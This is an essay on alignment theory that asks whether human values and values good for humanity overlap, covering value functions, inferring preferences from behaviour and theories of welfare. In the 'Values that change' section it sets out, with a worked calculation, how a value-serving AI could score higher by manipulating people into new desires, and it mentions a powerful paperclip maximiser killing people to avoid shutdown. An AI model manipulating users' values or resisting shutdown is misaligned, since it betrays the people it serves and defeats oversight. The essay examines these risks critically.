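# Human values and human-friendly values: how they differ and whether they can be shown to overlap

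## The two notions and the claim to be shown

What people want is often good for humanity, but not always. For example, many people with a cold want antibiotics, which do nothing against the viruses that cause colds, and each unnecessary course makes resistant bacteria more likely to spread. These patients mean no harm, but if doctors everywhere gave them what they want, humanity would gradually lose the drugs it needs to treat pneumonia and blood poisoning.

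Human values are what people want, care about or endorse, and we find out what they are by studying people. Human-friendly values are those that would have good results for humanity as a whole if a capable agent pursued them, whether or not anyone holds them. An agent here is anything that acts towards goals, such as a person, a government or an AI system. The wish for antibiotics on demand is a human value but, on the face of it, not a human-friendly one. The problem is how someone could show that a particular goal she means to pursue or build into a machine is both.

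Saying that the patient really values getting well, and is just wrong about viruses, replaces what she wants with what she would want if she knew more. That may be right, but the replacement needs its own defence. Better information also would not resolve every case. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) discusses the Moral Machine, an experiment that collected the intuitions of millions of people about the moral trade-offs a self-driving car might face. People in poorer countries tended to give more weight to the lives of high-status individuals. Gabriel and Ghazavi call such views widely endorsed but hard to justify. That is their moral judgement rather than a measurement of harm, so the case is less clear than the antibiotics one, but it does not rest on a factual mistake like the patient's.

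The word "value" can cause confusion because it has two senses. Gabriel and Ghazavi note that philosophers generally use it for what ought to be promoted in the world, while some writers on the design of technology use it for what is important to people in their lives. "Human values" must have the second, descriptive sense here, because in the first sense they would be good by definition and there would be little left to show.

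### Value functions and value space

To ask whether two sets of values overlap, we need to write both in a common form, and decision theory supplies one. A value function (economists say "utility function") assigns each possible outcome a number that represents how much better or worse it is than the others. Arbital's *Utility function* uses the example of assigning 0 to no ice cream, 5 to vanilla and 8 to chocolate. These numbers show the relative sizes of the differences between outcomes as well as their order, so the step from vanilla to chocolate is 60% as large as the step from no ice cream to vanilla.

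The sizes of the steps matter once there is risk. Under expected utility theory, an agent should multiply each outcome's number by its probability, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total. A 70% chance of chocolate, with nothing otherwise, comes to 5.6. Certain vanilla comes to 5, and an even chance of chocolate or nothing comes to 4. So this agent prefers the 70% chance of chocolate to certain vanilla, and prefers certain vanilla to the even chance.

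Doubling every number and adding five gives the outcomes scores of 5, 15 and 21. The order is the same, the upper step is still 60% of the lower one, and the three options come to 16.2, 15 and 13, so the agent chooses as before. Only the zero and the size of the unit have changed. *Terminology suggestion*, a forum post, compares this to the difference between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Two value functions that differ only in this way count as the same one. A bigger number in Anna's value function than in Ben's therefore does not mean that Anna wants the thing more, which will matter later for combining people's values.

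Value space is the set of all possible value functions, each of which is a complete ranking of outcomes that also specifies how much better one is than another. Most of these functions would look mad to anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that the theory gives a minimal account of rationality, which leaves aside whether an agent's desires are appropriate. Value space therefore includes a function on which more paperclips are always better, just as it includes one on which less suffering is always better. The human region is the set of functions that count as human values under some stated definition, and the friendly region is the set of functions whose pursuit would be good for humanity under some stated standard. The overlap is the set of functions in both regions. A target is the particular value function, or the procedure for producing one, that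 somebody proposes to pursue or to give to an AI system.

A word like "happiness" is too imprecise to serve as an AI's goal. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness but still has to find a utility function for it. Many functions could be called "happiness". One might count moments of pleasure and another might measure satisfaction with a whole life, and the two could rank very different worlds highest. Someone who claims that happiness is both a human value and a human-friendly one still has to specify which function they mean.

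*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes two assumptions behind the map: that utility functions can represent what people prefer, and that preferences adequately represent what people value. It argues that people think with limited resources, hold values they cannot weigh on a single scale, and construct their preferences rather than recall existing ones. If that is right, no single point on the map represents any one person's values. Treating human values as a region helps a little, because when a person cannot rank two outcomes, every utility function that fits the comparisons she does make can count as hers. It does not help with preferences she forms only when somebody asks. The map is useful for stating claims exactly, but anyone who proves a claim on it must still explain how the points relate to actual people.

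### Two different tests of membership

In an interview quoted by the blog Afflictor, Bostrom says that only a very small subset of the large space of possible goals would, if fully realised, leave anything that people regard as valuable. He then describes the task as picking out goals that "sufficiently match our human goals". The first description concerns what the world would be like after a goal was realised, and the second concerns whether the goal resembles those people have, so the two need not pick out the same goals.

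A value belongs to the human region because of its relation to people's minds, such as somebody holding it or being disposed to endorse it on reflection, depending on the chosen definition. It belongs to the friendly region because of what pursuing it brings about. Either can change without the other. For example, giving antibiotics to patients with colds who want them is dangerous now because it helps bacteria become resistant. If chemists found an antibiotic to which bacteria could never become resistant, these patients would want the same thing as before, but giving it to them would mostly just waste money. Conversely, people may stop caring about something even though pursuing it would do as much good as ever.

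So friendliness depends on how the world works and on which outcomes are possible. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) imagines a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight in the legislature over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents, but they disagree about which side has fewer. Yudkowsky concludes that a perfectly friendly traffic controller sends cars to whichever side is actually safer. Interviewing every voter on that planet would not be enough to identify the friendly rule.

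Whether a value is human-friendly also depends on how powerful the agent holding it is. A lone collector who wants as many paperclips as possible fills a garage. A agent with the same goal and enough power to achieve it would kill everyone, because people might switch it off and because their bodies contain usable atoms. Bostrom (2014), in *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, holds that most final goals would destroy humanity "if the agent were capable enough to fully achieve those goals", though most of them are not evil in themselves. The label "Friendly" hardly applies to weak agents. LessWrong's wiki page *friendly artificial intelligence* classes some AIs as neither Friendly nor Unfriendly because they may be too weak to be superintelligences. There is also no reason to expect an agent's goals to improve by themselves as its power grows. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent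 Will*, argues for the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Evidence that a value did good when held by a weak agent is therefore poor evidence of what it would do in a powerful one.

On LessWrong's wiki discussion page *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, contributors argued in 2009 over whether "Friendly" simply means that humanity benefited, even if things could easily have gone otherwise. One test case was an AI that begins by flipping a fair coin and destroys humanity if it lands heads. It seems fairly clear that one lucky run does not make a value friendly, because the results its pursuit would have include those of heads as well as tails.

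Yudkowsky's description of friendly behaviour as behaviour "that a human would roughly call 'friendly'" complicates the distinction, because it makes human judgement part of the standard. If what is good for humanity is itself a matter of what people would approve, then human minds help determine both which values are human and which are human-friendly. In the second case, though, people's approval sets the standard that results have to meet, and a value can fail that standard even if everybody holds it. Yudkowsky wanted a "truly perfect" Friendly AI to do the friendly thing even when all its programmers were wrong about what that was.

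### Five claims

People who discuss whether human values are good for humanity may mean any of five claims. In what follows, H is the human region, F is the friendly region and t is the target.

| Claim | In symbols | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The two regions are identical | H = F | One value that lies in only one of them |
| Every human value is friendly | H ⊆ F | One human value that is not friendly |
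| Some value is both | H ∩ F ≠ ∅ | A proof that no human value is friendly |
| This target is human | t ∈ H | The target fails the definition of human values |
| This target is both | t ∈ H ∩ F | The target fails either test |

If the regions are identical, every human value is friendly. If every human value is friendly, then some value is both human and friendly, provided the human region, H, is not empty. H may be empty if the critics are right that value functions cannot represent what people value, and "every human value is friendly" would then be true only because there are no human values to check. Neither inference holds in reverse. For example, all human values might be friendly while some friendly values are not human. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, finds nothing implausible in a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human brains,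 whose highest goal is to serve humanity. Probably no living person wants only that, with no extra weight for her own life or her children's.

If this target is both human and friendly, then it is human, and at least one value is both. Again the converses fail. That a target is human doesn't show that it is friendly without the further premise that every human value is friendly. An argument that an AI system is safe because it has learned its goals from people needs something like this premise, even if nobody states it. A post on the blog Duck of Minerva reports that AI researchers, when pressed on what "value-aligned" means, typically answer "the user's values", and objects that a user may have misanthropic preferences, which a machine could learn and maximise. The opening case already counts against the premise, at least where "human values" means whatever people now want.

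It would be a mistake to replace this claim with "some value is both human and friendly". The wish that fewer people die of infections is very likely both, but that doesn't show that the rule "give every patient the drug she asks for", which is also human, is friendly. An existence argument can show that the search for a target is not hopeless, but it can't show where to look among human values or whether a given candidate is friendly.

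Sceptics can make the opposite mistake. A single unfriendly human value refutes the claim that all human values are friendly. But this target could still be both a human value and a human-friendly one, even if nearly every other human value is dangerous.

An argument with true premises can also fail if a term changes meaning between them. Suppose one premise is that everything people would want after long reflection is friendly, and another is that people want a certain thing now. It doesn't follow that this thing is friendly, because the argument uses "human" in two senses. The same problem arises with "friendly" if one premise concerns a weak agent and the other a very powerful one. In any argument about the overlap, the definition of human values, the standard of what is good for humanity, the possible outcomes and the power of the agent must therefore be specified and stay the same throughout.

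### Where the distinction comes from

The distinction is much older than the vocabulary. Rousseau, in *The Social Contract* (1762), separates the will of all, which is "no more than a sum of particular wills", from the general will, which considers only the common interest. He thought the general will could be derived from the particular wills, because opposing private interests cancel out and what remains is the general will, provided that citizens have adequate information and form no factions. But he also thought that a people is often deceived about its own good. *3.c.1. The will of all*, a University of Waterloo lecture on these chapters, concludes from this that the common interest is a matter of fact that most people may not know, so a vote of everyone does not settle it.

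Rousseau's will of all corresponds roughly to the sum of human values, and his general will to a human-friendly value. The match is only rough because the general will belongs to the citizens of one state. Rousseau says a state is like an individual in its dealings with outsiders, so what is good for its members may be bad for humanity. He also holds that we always will our own good, which comes close to assuming the overlap that needs to be shown.

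Rousseau's remark about guarantees is more relevant. He argues that a particular will may agree with the general will on some matter, but that the agreement cannot last, because a particular will tends to partiality. If it did always hold, "it would be the effect not of art, but of chance". Rousseau was thinking of a ruler, and nobody can promise today what a ruler will want tomorrow. A fixed value function does not change in this way, but the world does, and the boundary of the friendly region moves with it, so his worry still applies in another form.

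Yudkowsky introduced the term "Friendly" to writing on AI. He announced the first version of his text in April 2001, in a message headed *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* An introductory article, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), defines a Friendly AI by its results, as one that takes actions "on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity". Two years later Bostrom, citing Yudkowsky, argued that a superintelligence might become unstoppably powerful and so must have "human-friendly motivations". He left open how to understand friendliness and how to divide its benefits between people and other creatures. But he held that present approval was not enough, and warned of a "false utopia" that we might now judge desirable but in which things essential to human flourishing have been permanently lost.

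Later usage has blurred this. Tegmark (2017), in *Friendly AI*, credits the term to Yudkowsky but explains it as "AI whose goals are aligned with ours", and puts off the question of what "our goals" means. Taken literally, this explanation makes matching human goals sufficient for friendliness, which is the claim in dispute.

To show that a target is both human and human-friendly, we first have to settle what humans value, because until then we can't tell which targets count as human. Next we need a standard for what is good for humanity. We can then look for where the two notions differ and ask whether they overlap at all, because if they don't, no target can be both. Choosing a target makes sense only after that. It involves combining the values of many people, perhaps by a procedure such as coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal to do what people would agree in wanting if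 they knew more and thought longer. Finally, we need a proof that the chosen target is both, or another way to judge it if nobody can supply one.

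## Settling what humans value

Before we can call a target human, we have to decide which facts about people make it so. We could go by what people do, what they say they want, what they long for, what they would want if they knew more, or what they believe is right. These readings can disagree about a single person. Take a patient with a cold who has just asked her doctor for antibiotics:

| Reading | Where we look | What she might turn out to value |
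|---|---|---|
| Observed choices | What she does | The antibiotics |
| Stated preferences | What she tells a questioner | Antibiotics now, and drugs that still work for her grandchildren |
| Felt desire | What she longs for when she imagines it | Breathing freely and sleeping through the night |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she knew the facts and reasoned well | Rest and a warm drink |
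| Considered principles | What she believes people ought to do | Leaving medicines to those who need them |

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) gives a similar list, with six things an AI could follow: a person's instructions, her expressed intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if rational and informed, her interests or well-being, and values, meaning what the AI morally ought to do as the individual or society defines it. The list omits felt desire. Well-being is what is good for a person whether or not she wants it, so we can't learn from it what humans value. Instructions and intentions are too narrow because they concern one request at a time. King Midas, for example, asked that everything he touched turn to gold, but this was a poor guide to what he cared about.

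### From choices to principles

Observed choices are the easiest to study. Economists have long worked with them, and a machine can collect them while people go about their lives. But choices cover only the situations people meet, so they reveal little about rare emergencies. People also choose badly. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes an experiment in which children point to a tray with five treats or a tray with two, and receive the treats on the other tray. Three-year-olds often point to the five even though they understand the rule. Anyone who inferred their values from these choices would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

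Gabriel adds that people choose things that harm them, that some want to see others fail, and that people with few opportunities learn to want little. He treats all three as reasons not to let revealed preferences guide an AI. The first and third are stronger objections than the second to defining human values by revealed preferences, because an addict's choices and a deprived person's modest hopes may not reflect what they care about, whereas a man who enjoys a rival's ruin may value exactly that. Excluding malicious wants because they are bad would bring back the sense of "human values" in which human values are good by definition.

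Asking people about their values avoids some of these problems, because they can describe situations they have never faced and explain what they were trying to do. But their answers change with the order of the questions, and few people tell an interviewer about their spite.

Informed preferences would correct the patient's mistake about viruses, but nobody can observe them. Someone has to decide which facts to add and which reasoning to count as faulty, and two careful people may decide differently. As Gabriel notes, Hume also held that full information and sound reasoning about means are compatible with any goal, so a well-informed sadist may still want to hurt people. Some philosophers, including Kant and Derek Parfit, hold a broader view of rationality that rules out worthless goals, such as spending one's life counting blades of grass. They don't agree on which goals it rules out, and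 defining "rational" to include having good goals again makes human values friendly by definition. The same risk arises if someone uses informed desire to define both human values and, as some theories of welfare do, what is good for people.

Gabriel favours principles. They can cover what people's own wants and interests leave out, such as the welfare of animals and of people not yet born, and they can combine the freedom to direct an AI with limits on harming others. He uses "values" in the philosophers' sense, but adds that in practice an AI would follow people's beliefs about value, and only those beliefs can define the human region. The weakness of relying on principles is that people hold conflicting ones and often fail to live by their own.

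A reading that yields only a ranking of options also leaves out why someone prefers one option to another, as Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. On their account, people construct their preferences from concepts such as honesty, beauty and health, which both describe a thing and evaluate it. A person judges the options under each concept, weighs the judgements against each other as far as she can, and then decides. The weighing may fail, for example when someone choosing between a democracy where she risks poverty and a prosperous country without political freedom finds neither better, but doesn't find them equally good either.

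The reasons behind people's preferences matter most when something new turns up. Sotala gives the example of American law, which once gave landowners unlimited control of the space above their land. When aeroplanes arrived, Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. A record that people preferred unlimited ownership would not have predicted the change, but knowing why owners cared about the air above their land might have. Two people can rank every outcome they have seen in the same way and still have different value functions, if they would rank new outcomes differently. A powerful AI would bring about many outcomes that nobody has seen, so it matters a great deal whose value function we have described.

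### Longing and social norms

In *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, Wentworth (2025) defends the reading of human values as felt desire. He suggests that people can find their values by imagining things and noticing which of them fill them with yearning. His own include a great night of dancing, certain restaurant dishes and a mathematical theory of how minds work inside. He uses "goodness" to mean whatever people tell one another to value, such as not stealing, sharing toys, obeying teachers and not picking your nose. What people yearn for overlaps with goodness, most of all in love, but the two often conflict. For example, a gay man in a society that condemns homosexuality usually still desires men but also comes to feel ashamed. Wentworth doesn't recommend ignoring norms altogether, since doing so may leave people friendless, broke or in prison. He would keep the norms that help people get what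 they yearn for and drop the rest.

Steven Byrnes, replying to Wentworth's essay, describes a twelve-year-old girl who loves the clothes that older teenagers wear, rolls her eyes when her parents praise kindness, and arranges her pillows in a way she has never mentioned to anyone. Only her taste in pillows developed without other people's influence, but her love of the clothes is also her own. She longs to wear them and would feel insulted if someone told her she was only copying. Byrnes thinks Wentworth contrasts the pillows with the parents' lessons and overlooks the clothes. Wentworth accepts that a norm becomes part of a person's values once they long for the thing itself, even if the norm came from someone else. If the girl merely wants people to like her, she values being liked rather than the clothes.

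Wei Dai's objection is harder to answer. It concerns a sadist who loves torturing animals but whose parents taught him that it is wrong. By Wentworth's definitions, torture is among his values and restraint is only goodness, so it seems he should hold back only when that lets him torture more later. Wentworth answers that the man has practical reasons to stop, such as keeping his friends, but accepts that if nearly everyone enjoyed torturing animals, people should do a lot of it by the standard of their own values. The definition still works as an account of what the sadist values, since some people do enjoy cruelty, but the case counts against the advice to act on whatever we long for. Dai treats longing and learned norms as two possible sources of his own real values, and expects to identify those values only after much more philosophy.

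Longing also fails to distinguish some cases that most people would treat differently. Another commenter compares the gay man with a heroin addict, since both crave something their society condemns. The commenter says the two differ in what they want to want. On this view, the addict is right to think he wants to be rid of his craving, while a gay man who hates his own desires is wrong to think so. Some values also bring no longing. One reader of the essay firmly believes in helping sick friends but finds shopping for them merely annoying.

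The gap Wentworth describes is between two readings of "human values", so the essay's title is not evidence that human values aren't human-friendly. What he calls goodness is a body of social norms, which are facts about people just as longings are. If human values are defined as considered principles, they even include the norms that people sincerely hold. What is good for humanity is a separate matter, since a norm can serve humanity well, as the one against stealing mostly does, or badly, as the condemnation of gay men did.

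### Why behaviour does not fix values

Suppose we want to find out what someone values by watching her. Her behaviour depends both on her values and on how she reasons, including her habits, biases and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write this as p(R) = π, where R is her value function (they say "reward function"), p is her way of reasoning, which they call her planner, and π is what she would do in every situation. Watching her can at best reveal π. Recovering R from π is like recovering one factor from a product, since 12 is 3 × 4 but also −3 × −4.

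Their example is a hand of poker. Alice has very good cards and can call or fold. Bob can beat her only if he holds one particular pair, which is unlikely, though he has been playing confidently. She calls. She may want his money and have worked out that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the pair. Her call is therefore consistent with wanting to win and with wanting to lose.

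More observation could tell these women apart, because they have different beliefs. If we showed Alice that Bob's hand was weak, she would call if she wanted money and fold if she was in love. But observation could not distinguish the Alice who wants money from a contrary Alice, who has the opposite values and picks the option she values least. If the Alice who wants money scores calling +1 and folding −1 and picks the highest score, contrary Alice scores calling −1 and folding +1 and picks the lowest. Both call, and they would act alike in every other hand, because reversing both the values and the way of choosing leaves behaviour unchanged. Asking her wouldn't help, because her answers are behaviour too.

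The planner −p treats any value function as if it were its opposite, so (−p)(R) = p(−R), and therefore (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. The problem extends beyond opposites, because for any behaviour and any value function, some planner produces that behaviour from that value function, even if only one that ignores the values.

Scientists often choose the simplest explanation that fits the data, but this gives little reason to reject contrary Alice, even though she sounds far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Adding two minus signs turns the program for the Alice who wants money into the program for contrary Alice, so the two explanations are about equally simple. Some absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible, for example that Alice values nothing and just runs through her behaviour, or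 that she values doing exactly what she does at each moment. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, and these contain little else.

They also conjecture that a sensible account of a person is much longer than the shortest one, because it has to record the size of every bias. For example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affect how much they will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the right account is the shortest. The result about opposites is more worrying, and it requires only a language in which negation takes little code. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post, observes that two theories of physics that always make the same predictions are interchangeable in practice.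 When two value functions predict the same behaviour, the choice between them matters once an AI acts on one, because it may then work for exactly what Alice doesn't want.

### What assumptions about error cost

We can be less agnostic about human error if we assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones. A common formula, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* discusses, makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to exp(β × its expected value), where β measures how reliably the person picks what she values. If Alice can only call or fold, her odds of calling are exp(β × (value of calling − value of folding)). If she calls 88% of the time, the odds are about 7.4 to 1, so β times the difference in value is about 2. Calling is therefore worth about 2 more to her than folding if β = 1, and about 2 less if β = −1. Her choices fit both, but people who use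 the formula require that β not be negative, which excludes contrary Alice.

The formula treats mistakes as random slips, but people make the same mistakes repeatedly. A patient who asks for antibiotics with every cold would seem to value antibiotics for their own sake. Researchers can add known biases to the model one by one, but any bias they miss will look like a value. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes a more general assumption, resource rationality, under which many apparent errors come from a sensible use of limited time, memory and attention, as when habit saves the effort of planning. This would make contrary Alice implausible and give more weight to choices that people made after longer thought. The paper claims only that resource rationality may avoid the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann consider the related idea that biases were optimal in some ancestral environment.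 They think it is extremely hard to apply and object that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

Looking inside Alice's head would help only if we could interpret what we found. If she were a program that computed a number labeled "probability of winning" from the cards and called the bet whenever it exceeded one half, we would conclude that she wanted money, but only by trusting that the label was accurate. Neurons have no labels, so we couldn't interpret a human brain this way.

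Observation cannot supply any of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative, since they concern what counts as nearly rational and which values are likely before any behaviour is observed. People make such assumptions about each other every day and often, but not always, agree. In studies they cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known gambling puzzle, with some changing their minds after hearing an argument. Assuming that nobody is like contrary Alice carries little risk. The riskier assumptions decide whether a habit is a mistake or a preference, such as whether a man who works every weekend loves his job or can't stop. Anyone who claims to have learned human values from data has to list these assumptions among their premises, and more data will not refute a critic who rejects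 one of them.

### Values that change

Even a correct account of what people value goes out of date. Views about sexuality and acceptable speech have shifted within a few decades, so a claim that an AI's target matches human values should specify the period. An AI's actions may also change the values by which people later judge it, which Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, calls "performative target shift". Widespread use of AI might, for example, make people more willing to let machines act on their own.

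A system that serves whatever values people have at each moment can succeed by giving people what they want, or by getting them to want what it can easily give. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the system can expect to do better by manipulating people even if it is nearly certain that the values it would then serve are false. As an invented example, suppose the system expects to score 10 by a woman's value function if it leaves her values unchanged. If it instead makes her obsessed with something trivial, it expects to score 9.5 by her original values and 100 by the new ones. If it assigns a 1% probability to the obsession reflecting what she really values, its expected score from manipulating her is 0.99 × 9.5 + 0.01 × 100, or about 10.4, which is more than 10.

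She may not even complain afterwards. Wentworth compares such changes to heroin. People's present values give them reason to avoid such a change, but once it has happened they have no particular reason, from their own point of view, to undo it. A system could in this way turn a target that nobody held into a human value, and the target would then be human only because the system had changed what people value.

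We could prevent this by holding the system to the values people have at launch, but a system built on the values of 1950 would now be enforcing views that many people have abandoned. We could instead ask what people would have come to value without the system's influence. No one can observe that, and since people have always shaped each other's values, we would need some way to tell teaching from manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann propose that a system overrides a person's values when it puts her in situations where she acts badly by her own value function. We can apply this test only if we already know that function, and a system that merely failed to make her perfectly rational would also count as overriding her values. They concede that their formalism does not yet capture mental integrity or self-determination.

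The least circular starting point for a proof of overlap is what people valued before the system could affect them. Those values need not be final, since people may revise them, and some proposals would have an AI extrapolate them.

### Whether there are human values at all

Großmann concludes from this variety and change that alignment with human values is not well defined. That is right until somebody specifies the people, the date and the reading, after which a claim about what those people value can be true or false. A more radical view is that there are no human values to find, because "values" is just a convenient and rather poor way to describe behaviour. In a 1973 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson, seminary students on their way to give a talk passed a man who seemed to need help. Presumably most of them valued kindness, yet only about 10% of those in a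 hurry helped him, against 63% of those with time to spare. Conflicting wants can also cancel out, so someone who craves cake but wants to lose weight may do nothing that reveals either wish. And no part of the brain seems to store values separately from memories, beliefs and habits. On this view, there is no fact about what a person really values, just as there is no fact about whether a mountain with three summits is really one mountain or three.

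The number of mountains depends on a convention, but once surveyors adopt one there is a correct count, and the convention doesn't affect the height of the ground. The comparison suggests that what humans value also has a correct answer once we choose a reading of "human values". What a person does, says, longs for and believes right are all facts, and each reading selects some of them. The seminary students show that values don't determine behaviour by themselves. The equation p(R) = π already implies this, since hurry can affect p, the way a student gets from valuing help to giving it.

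A value could also be real even if it is spread through the brain and sensitive to context. Sotala suggests, as a preliminary definition, that values are concepts that summarize situations in which we have received rewards, and that these concepts have come to feel good or bad in themselves. The feeling can vary with circumstances. For example, rats usually dislike intensely salty tastes, but rats short of salt want them even if they have never tried them while short of salt.

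The sceptics are right that people probably don't have a single complete, stable value function that every method would uncover, and a proof that assumes they do will fail. Claims about particular values are much easier to defend. Hardly anyone wants a random injury or the death of someone she loves, and people's choices, statements, feelings and principles nearly always agree on this. Those four kinds of evidence are far less likely to agree on whether people should upload their minds to computers, or whether the world should keep a little suffering to prevent endless boredom, and a complete value function has to rank those outcomes too.

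## Settling what is good for humanity

To tell whether a goal is human-friendly, we need a standard for judging its results. The easiest place to start is with what makes one person's life go well for her, which philosophers call well-being or welfare. This is narrower than goodness in general, since giving a kidney to a stranger may be admirable and still leave the donor worse off.

### What is good for one person

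Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, sorts theories of well-being into three kinds: hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories.

According to hedonism, a life goes better the more happiness and the less suffering it contains. The pleasures of quenching a thirst and of reading a tragedy don't feel alike, so Parfit suggests that they share a relation to our desires: we want them while we are having them. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being happy and confused. On this version of hedonism, thinking clearly was better for him, even in torment.

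The best-known counterexample to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*. The machine would give you whatever experiences you liked for the rest of your life, such as writing a great novel, and you would never know that they weren't real. Nozick thought it would be a big mistake to plug in, because we want to do things, not just feel as if we were doing them. Hedonists can reply that people who care about real achievements tend to end up happier, so we would recoil from the machine even if only happiness mattered.

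Desire theories explain the recoil directly, because someone who wants to write a novel doesn't get what she wants from the machine. But not every satisfied desire helps the person who has it. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and hoping that he recovers. If the stranger is cured years later and Parfit never hears of it, Parfit's life has gone no better. We could count only desires about one's own life, but adding those up doesn't work. Suppose somebody injects you with a drug that makes you wake every morning with an intense desire for another dose. The doses bring no pleasure, but you will always have enough of them. Thousands of strong, satisfied desires would outweigh your one wish not to be an addict. Parfit finds it more plausible to count only preferences about a whole life or a large part of one.

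People's preferences about their whole lives may also rest on ignorance. In the encyclopedia's example, an orphan who grew up in a monastery chooses to remain a monk because he doesn't know what working as a cook or a gardener would be like. According to informed-desire theories, what is good for him is what he would want if he knew. But if Hume was right that full information is compatible with any goal, these theories imply that the best life for someone could be one spent counting blades of grass, or hurting people without being caught.

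On objective-list theories, some things are good for people whether or not they want them, such as knowledge, love and the development of their abilities, and others are bad for them, such as being deceived. The obvious objection is that someone could have everything on the list and enjoy none of it. Parfit mentions a combined view on which neither the listed goods nor the desire for them has much value alone, so what is good for someone is to know things, to love and to be active while strongly wanting to. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* notes that Parfit's scheme leaves out theories on which a life goes well if the person living it is satisfied with it or endorses it.

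The theories can disagree widely about what is good for a person, such as a gifted mathematician who keeps a bakery's accounts. She wants to keep this job because she has never imagined another life. If she knew all the facts about her options, she would most want to count blades of grass. She could also return to mathematics and solve an important problem, which would bore her, or plug into the experience machine.

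| Theory | Best life for her | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | The machine | It would give her the most pleasure |
| Actual desire | The bakery | It is what she wants |
| Informed desire | Counting grass | It is what she would want if she knew the facts |
| Objective list | Mathematics | Knowledge and achievement are good for her even if she doesn't want them |

On the combined view, the mathematics would do her little good unless she came to care about it. The encyclopedia adds a similar condition to the informed-desire theory, so that giving her what she would want if she were better informed benefits her only if she actually comes to want it. An agent that gave people what their better-informed selves would have chosen might therefore do them no good, even according to the theory that seems to recommend it.

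The case is contrived, because the theories agree about most of what happens to people. Hunger, chronic pain and the death of a child are bad for nearly everyone under every one of these theories.

### From one person to many

Even if we settle on one theory of welfare, we have to decide how to weigh many lives together. Suppose that 0 stands for a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it, and that a small society can choose among four plans:

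| Plan | Welfare of each person | Total | Average | Total with priority | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlet | 81, 4 | 85 | 42.5 | 11 | 4 |
| Boom | 100, 36, 1, 1 | 138 | 34.5 | 18 | 1 |
| Suburb | 36, 36, 36, 4 | 112 | 28 | 20 | 4 |
| Safety net | 25, 25, 16, 16 | 82 | 20.5 | 18 | 16 |

Boom has the highest total welfare and Hamlet the highest average. Giving priority to the worse off means counting a benefit for more when it goes to someone with lower welfare. One simple way to do this is to add up the square roots of people's welfare, so that raising someone from 1 to 4 counts as much as raising someone from 81 to 100. Suburb comes out best on this measure. A floor is a minimum that nobody may fall below. If it is set at 9, only Safety net meets it.

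Each standard has a drawback. The total is highest in Boom, even though two of its four people have lives barely worth living. The average in Hamlet would rise to 81 if its poorer member had never been born. Priority depends on how much extra weight the worse off get, and the choice of square roots is arbitrary. A strict floor can rule out a plan because one person falls just short of it.

All four standards also need more information than a value function contains. We have to compare one person's welfare with another's. And where plans differ in how many people exist, the total depends on where we put the zero, so we have to decide which lives are worth living before we can add them up. Hamlet's total is 3 higher than Safety net's, but if we added 2 to everyone's number, Safety net would be ahead, 90 to 89. Moving the zero makes no difference to an agent's own choices, as we saw earlier,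 but here it changes which society is better.

### Individuals or the species

"Good for humanity" might mean good for each human being. Almost no large policy meets that test, since somebody usually loses. The four standards above use a looser reading, in which humanity's good depends on the welfare of its members taken together. A third reading treats the species as an entity with its own interests, the most obvious of which would be survival.

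*Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* (Hou and Green, 2023) comes close to the third reading. It proposes that AI systems should serve five values: survival, continued existence across generations, society, education and truth. These apply to humanity as a group, so not everyone has to have children, and some people may die to protect others. Hou and Green also want people to flourish, but they put survival first. They draw on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that humankind must exist because there would be no morality without it. They argue that valuing extinction is absurd because extinction would leave nobody to value anything.

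The argument shows that valuing requires someone to do it, but not that survival is always better, because people can value what happens after they are gone. Parents want their children's lives to go well even after their own deaths, and a last generation could likewise prefer that nobody came after it.

There might be good reason to let humanity end. Suppose a virus leaves a thousand survivors healthy, each with a lifetime welfare of 80, but any children they have will live in agony, at −50. If they have no children, humanity ends after a thousand good lives. If every generation has a thousand children, the species survives, but each new generation lowers total welfare by 50,000. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) thinks it clearly wrong to conceive even one child knowing that the child's life will be worse than nothing. It is hard to see how the survival of the species could make it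 right to conceive thousands of such children.

A species also has no feelings or desires beyond those of its members, so it could have a welfare of its own only under something like an objective-list theory. It seems better to treat humanity's survival as extremely important for the sake of the people who would live. Its importance then depends on how much we count people who will never exist if humanity dies out.

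### People who do not yet exist

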